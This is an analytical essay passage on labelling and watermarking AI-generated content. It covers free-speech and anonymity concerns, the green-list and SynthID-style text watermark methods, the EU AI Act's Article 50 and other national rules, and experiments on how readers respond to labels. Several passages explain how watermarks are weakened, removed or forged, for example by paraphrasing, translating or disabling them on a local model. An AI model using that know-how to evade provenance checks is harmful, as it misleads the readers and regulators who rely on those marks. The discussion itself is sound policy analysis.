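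A label stating that AI drafted a leaflet would not have identified McIntyre, but enforcing the requirement can threaten anonymity. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a law aimed at bots can expose people it was not meant to cover. Suppose a furnace engineer criticises the air board from an anonymous account because she would lose her job if her employer recognised her, and someone reports the account as an unlabelled bot. Her posts can't prove that she wrote them, so she may have to send a passport or appear on a video call, and she may lose the account if she refuses. A board member who dislikes her criticism could report her to force that choice.

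Language models have strengthened this argument since 2019. Relying on clues such as stilted phrasing was always unfair to people who write in a second language, and those clues no longer show that software wrote a text. Investigators now have little evidence besides the speaker's identity.

Several safeguards would reduce the danger to anonymous speakers. Some state courts already require a plaintiff to produce evidence of a legal wrong before they will order a website to identify an anonymous critic, and judges could require the same of anyone who alleges that an account is a bot. Personhood credentials could show that a speaker is human without naming her. Requiring the company that offers the chatbot to add the label would avoid the problem almost entirely, because nobody would have to prove she is a person. But people who run a freely downloaded model on their own computers have no such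 company to add the label, so this rule would miss those most determined to deceive.

Lamo and Calo also object that bot labels fit the state's aims poorly, because honest bots must carry them but humans who lie for money need not. This objection applies more to a general labeling duty than to California's 2018 law, which covers only people who intend to deceive. Lamo and Calo further worry that a system built to find and tag bots would give platforms and less scrupulous governments a ready tool for censorship. Turkey's orders against Grok posts make this worry credible.

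### Whether listeners' rights support labels

If free speech law protects machine-generated text for its readers' sake, a label might seem easy to justify, because readers still get the text, along with more information. *Zauderer* supports this view. As Rakoff explained, commercial speech is protected mainly because its information is valuable to consumers, so a seller has little ground to object to disclosing a fact. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that disclosures about training data let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

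The Supreme Court has rejected the same argument for political speech. Ohio defended its law partly by saying that McIntyre's name would be useful to voters. The Court answered that a "simple interest in providing voters with additional relevant information" does not justify making a writer include what she would rather leave out. A voter arguably has more need to know that a video of a candidate is fake than a shopper has to know how a shop set the price of a coat. Yet a law requiring the shopper's label is more likely to survive in court. The difference comes from the speaker's freedom to choose her message and from distrust of officials who regulate speech about themselves, not from listeners' interests.

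A listener's right also serves mainly to stop the government from blocking speech. Corliss Lamont could demand that the Post Office stop holding back a magazine mailed to him, but he had no right to make the magazine's editors print a statement of their loyalties. Readers who want to know whether a chatbot wrote a letter can ask a legislature for a labelling law, but they have no constitutional right to one. Their interest in knowing only helps the state defend the law once it has passed.

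Developers who rely on their users' rights have a weaker case against labels than those who claim the output as their own speech. In *Garcia*, Character.AI invoked its users' rights as listeners. A notice that a chatbot's words come from a machine does not take away those rights, so the company would have to show that the notice misleads users or drives them away. xAI claims that Grok's answers are its own message, so it can object that a label interferes with that message. Character.AI could also bring a compelled-speech claim, because a notice on its app would be its own statement even if the chat is not, but courts would normally review that claim under *Zauderer*.

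Listeners' interests can also be a reason to reject a particular label. If the air district marked every letter that involved AI, the clerk might discount the resident's letter even though she meant everything she signed. The clerk would learn more if the district asked on its form whether the named person had read and approved the letter, and the resident would not have to describe her own argument as a machine's.

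## How machine-made content is marked, and what labels do for readers

A question on the air district's comment form works only if people answer it honestly. Lawmakers in Europe, China and California have therefore required the companies whose tools generate content to mark it as machine-made before anyone publishes it. The marks are visible labels, signed metadata and watermarks.

A visible label is a notice such as "AI-generated" below a video. The publisher or platform usually adds it. Everyone can read it, but it can be cropped out of a copy. Platforms also make labeling mistakes. In August 2026, X put a "Made with AI" tag on the departing White House press secretary's resignation post, and the tag then disappeared, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026).

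Signed metadata is a record, stored inside a file, of the tool that made or changed the file. The company behind the tool adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect later tampering. Many developers follow C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer free checkers. But a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and a letter pasted into a web form has no file to hold one.

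A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In text, the signal usually lies in the choice of words. The developer adds the signal as the model generates the text, and only someone with the developer's secret key or access to its detector can check for it. OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark in its images because metadata can hold more detail and a watermark survives more kinds of copying.

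| Mark | Who applies it | Who can read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The publisher, the platform or the tool's maker | Anyone | Cropping, or never adding it |
| Signed metadata | The company whose tool made the file | Anyone with checking software | A screenshot or file conversion |
| Text watermark | The developer, during generation | Holders of the key and people the developer lets use its detector | Thorough paraphrasing or translation |

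### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that many later explanations use. The method relies on the random draw a model uses to pick each word.

1. The software combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green share is γ (gamma), for example one half.
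3. It raises the probability of every green word a little, lowers the red ones to match, and draws the next word. After "The fee would hurt", "families" might rise from 30% to 40% because it is green, while "renters" falls from 20% to 12% because it is red.
4. It makes a new split for the following word, so "families" may be red the next time.

Because the lists keep changing, readers don't notice the model favouring particular words. The bias against red words is also slight, so the model still uses one when nothing else fits.

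The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to reconstruct the green list at each position and counts how many words are green. A person who has never seen the key will use green words about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words and G the number that are green. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a letter has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 140 green words. Chance predicts 100, so the surplus is 40. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, and z is about 5.7. Roughly one unmarked letter in 100 million would score that high by luck. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic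 is the same.)

### Short passages, edits and false accusations

The same share of green words is much weaker evidence in a short passage. If 14 of 20 words are green, the share is still 70%, but z is only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked passages of that length would have at least as many green words. A one-line comment is therefore too short to watermark reliably.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because each word's list depends on the word before it, so replacing one word affects the count at both that position and the next. If someone replaces 50 non-adjacent words in the 200-word letter, about 100 positions return to chance, the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 120, and z drops to 2.8. Replacing every second word would erase the watermark.

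OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (some 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was much worse for mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. Detection also fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI had set the detector so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages.

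A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a clerk tests 1,000 letters of 150 words each, 900 written by residents themselves and 100 generated by ChatGPT with a watermark. The detector would catch about 80 of the generated letters and wrongly flag nine of the residents' letters, so about one in ten flagged letters would be human-written. If ChatGPT had generated only ten of the 1,000, more than half of the flagged letters would be human-written. The clerk could require a higher score before flagging a letter, but the detector would then miss more of the generated ones.

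Other software looks for AI-sounding style. It needs no key, but its errors can be far worse. Liang and colleagues tested seven such detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023). On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, so it should avoid this bias, but it will flag a resident who quotes a long chatbot answer to rebut it.

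### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The most far-reaching marking duty in Europe is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*). A later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Ball (2026) in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The duty began to apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on that date (Jonniaux, 2026, *AI Act*). Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

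Article 50 separately requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, to visibly disclose deepfakes, though artists and satirists may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg cautions that the invisible mark in Claude's text does not fulfil this second duty, and that ordinary marketing is not automatically a matter of public interest.

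Both duties have large exceptions. A provider need not mark the output of a tool that only assists with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. A publisher need not label a text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. News organisations can use their existing editorial procedures to meet these conditions, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Next Web finds it strange that a wholly generated article can therefore appear without a label while a proofread email may carry a mark. But the exception for publishers has a rationale, since someone has adopted the text as their own and is accountable for it.

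In a European air district, a resident who uses a chatbot to write her own letter would not have to label it, because the deployer's duty does not cover personal, non-professional use. The operator of the 20,000 letters might be acting professionally, but letters to a regulator are not obviously publications meant to inform the public. Only the chatbot's provider would clearly have a duty.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. By 18 November it had 266 signatories. The section for providers had 103 and the section for deployers had 219. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the section for providers. xAI was not on the list, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

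The duty to mark does little for an ordinary reader. Ball calls it "Machine-Only Transparency", since someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who devised a text watermark in 2022 and later left OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

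### The watermark in Claude's text

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark all their text worldwide. By early December it had extended watermarking to many older models, though on some the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, rather than a green-list method. When several words are plausible, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and", a random number settles the choice. Anthropic derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs them through a knockout contest, using the key to pick the winner of each round. A detector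 with the key can later check whether the words in a long passage are the kind that tend to win.

The method changes the source of the randomness used to choose words, whereas the green-list method changes the odds of each word. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean the same thing, so a watermark must sometimes make the model pick a worse word. That is a fair criticism of a green list. But even without a watermark, Claude draws words at random and does not always pick the best one, and the new source of randomness should leave each word as likely as before.

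Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from its Gemini chatbot and found that the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. Gruber reasonably replies that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. Google also had people compare answers side by side, and their finding no difference in quality is somewhat better evidence that marking does not make the answers worse.

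Other users worried about the consequences of detection. The investor Bill Gurley said that Anthropic would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if it alone could read the mark. The company has since opened its detector to eligible regulators, police, journalists, researchers, schools, EU civil society groups and some businesses. A student whose school uses the detector may still be unable to check the result herself. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, feared that the mark would create a digital trail of private thoughts, but Anthropic states that it holds no information about the user or the conversation. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*.

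In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a watermark treats every use of AI alike, which helps people who dislike AI accuse honest users of cheating. He adds that the law was aimed at deepfakes, a threat he considers overblown, and that Anthropic marks text that the code of practice exempts, including translations and cleaned-up drafts.

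Anthropic's partial answer is that when Claude only corrects grammar, nearly all the words remain the writer's, leaving almost none that could carry the watermark. When Claude translates, however, it chooses every word. If the resident writes her objections to the furnace fee in Spanish and has Claude translate them, her letter will carry as strong a mark as one generated from a single line of instructions. Masnick's objection is most convincing in her case, since she supplied all the thought and would look the most suspicious.

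Masnick also doubted Anthropic's explanation that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. OpenAI's announcement in October supports him: it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU and let business customers elsewhere turn the feature on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company kept its detector off the public web because it could make errors.

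Besides aiding compliance, marks help companies avoid training new models on the output of old ones, as the developer Donn Felker pointed out. Aadit Sheth, of a firm called The Narrative Company, argued that readers should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's thinking. The watermark works well for filtering training data, where a developer can tolerate some errors, but less well for Sheth's purpose, because the resident's translated letter can carry a watermark and still reflect her thinking.

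### Rules in China, California and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the path from the generator to the reader. Services that generate text, images, audio or video must attach labels that people can notice, along with hidden metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. Users who post generated material must declare it. Platforms check each file for metadata and label the post as generated if they find metadata, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected of being generated if they detect other traces.

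If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one, as long as the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The measures give readers more information than the European marking duty does, but they also give the authorities more. The authorities could use a reference number and the provider's records to trace an anonymous post to the person who generated it.

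California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer the detection tools that state agencies may use on comments, put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible one. The disclosure rules don't cover text, for which watermarks are least reliable. From 2027, large platforms will have to show users any provenance data they find, and from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to build in such records.

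South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a service relies on generative AI and label what it produces, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will enforce the rules.

### What readers do with a label

Researchers have found that labels clearly affect whether people recognise and trust machine-made content, but have much less effect on whether it changes their minds.

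Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or with none. The labels made people significantly more likely to believe a post was AI-made, and their trust in the label depended on its design. Labels did not significantly change whether people would like, comment on or share a post. The participants were looking at posts for a study, so someone scrolling quickly through a feed might not notice the label.

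In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, so a label that explained how someone had used AI might reduce trust less.

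In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Every label they tested on 7,579 Americans reduced belief in the content's claims. This helps readers when a claim is false but harms them when it is true, and a label about how content was made doesn't show whether its claims are true.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) also found, across 13 experiments in settings such as teaching and investment, that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not mention it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. An honest resident therefore has a reason not to mention her AI use, though she then risks being exposed by a detector.

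Labels have done little to limit persuasion in experiments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved people's support for a policy by nearly ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views.

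This fits with the results for headlines. Readers have to take a headline on trust, so doubts about its source matter, but they can judge an argument about the cost of a furnace for themselves. A label that doesn't reduce the argument's influence does no harm if the argument is sound, but it doesn't protect readers if the argument rests on invented figures.

Video may be harder to discount. In three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct, and warned some of them that it was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The studies were small, but the result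 should worry legislators who expect disclaimers to stop fake videos of candidates from misleading voters.

### Fisher's case for labels, and the risk of selective enforcement

In *Something AI Should Tell You* (2025), Sarah Fisher makes a philosophical case for labels. She argues that people have epistemic and expressive interests in being able to identify synthetic content, where epistemic interests are those in forming accurate beliefs. A video of a board member accepting an envelope of cash, for example, is normally good evidence because a camera had to be there to record it. If viewers cannot tell fakes from recordings, they may believe fakes or stop trusting real recordings. People also use public discussion to learn what others think, which they cannot do if they mistake generated posts for their neighbours' opinions.

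Fisher concludes that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content in public forums. Her conclusion does not depend on evidence that labels reduce persuasion, because readers can have an interest in knowing where a message came from even if they then agree with it. The experiments on trust do count against her proposal, since labels that make people doubt true statements damage the interest in accurate beliefs that they are meant to serve. Fisher could reply that readers will learn to interpret labels as labels become common, but nobody has yet followed readers for long enough to find out.

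The philosophers Bartek Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert object to mandatory labels on political content because such a law would be open to selective enforcement. Regulators could not pursue every unlabelled post, so they would have to choose which ones to pursue. Suppose both supporters and opponents of the furnace fee post unlabelled AI pictures, and the authorities fine only the opponents. Each fine would look lawful on its own, and a court looking at one case at a time might never notice the pattern.

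Even if officials enforce every law selectively, including speed limits, doing so is more troubling with political posts. A post may well criticise the people who supervise the regulator, whereas drivers don't usually speed to criticise the police. In Montana, the complaints about AI-altered flyers came from the candidates the flyers mocked.

The objection about biased enforcement is weaker against a duty on developers to mark everything their models generate, because a regulator would not need to judge the politics of any post. It is stronger against Article 50's rule for published text, where somebody has to decide what counts as a matter of public interest and whether an editor actually reviewed the text. Fisher's plan gives those decisions to platforms, which avoids direct state enforcement, but platforms can have their own political preferences and governments can pressure them. Publishing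 every enforcement decision, with reasons, would make a pattern of bias easier to see under either system.

### What a mark can prove

A detected watermark shows that a particular company's model probably produced or processed a passage, but not who directed the model. The operator's letters, generated from a sentence of instructions, could score as high as the resident's translation, for which the resident supplied every argument.

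Adding the user's identity to the mark would help investigators, but it would also expose anonymous speakers. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Provenance rules might reveal her identity even though she has not used AI. For example, signed metadata from a camera can record the device and the time of filming. She could strip the metadata, but viewers who had come to expect it might then dismiss her footage as fake.

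The presence or absence of a mark doesn't show whether a text is true. A watermarked letter may state the price of a heat pump correctly, for example. Someone could use a mark to discredit a true document by having a chatbot paraphrase an engineer's leaked memo about falsified emissions tests and then announcing that a detector had found AI in it. Researchers have also shown that attackers can learn to forge some watermarks.

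The absence of a mark is weaker evidence of a text's origin than its presence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a passage may be too short for a mark to be detected, or that someone may have paraphrased or translated it elsewhere. Readers may still take an unlabelled item as genuine. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020), an experimental study of warnings on false news, found a similar effect: when only some false headlines carried a warning, people thought the others were more accurate than they did when no headlines carried one.

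An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can usually switch off any watermark its developer built in, because the operator controls the software that chooses the words. When OpenAI launched its watermark in October, it was also optional for customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, as an automated network normally would. The 20,000 letters could therefore reach the air district unmarked while the resident's translated letter carried a mark, so a clerk who screened out marked letters would discard hers and keep the operator's.
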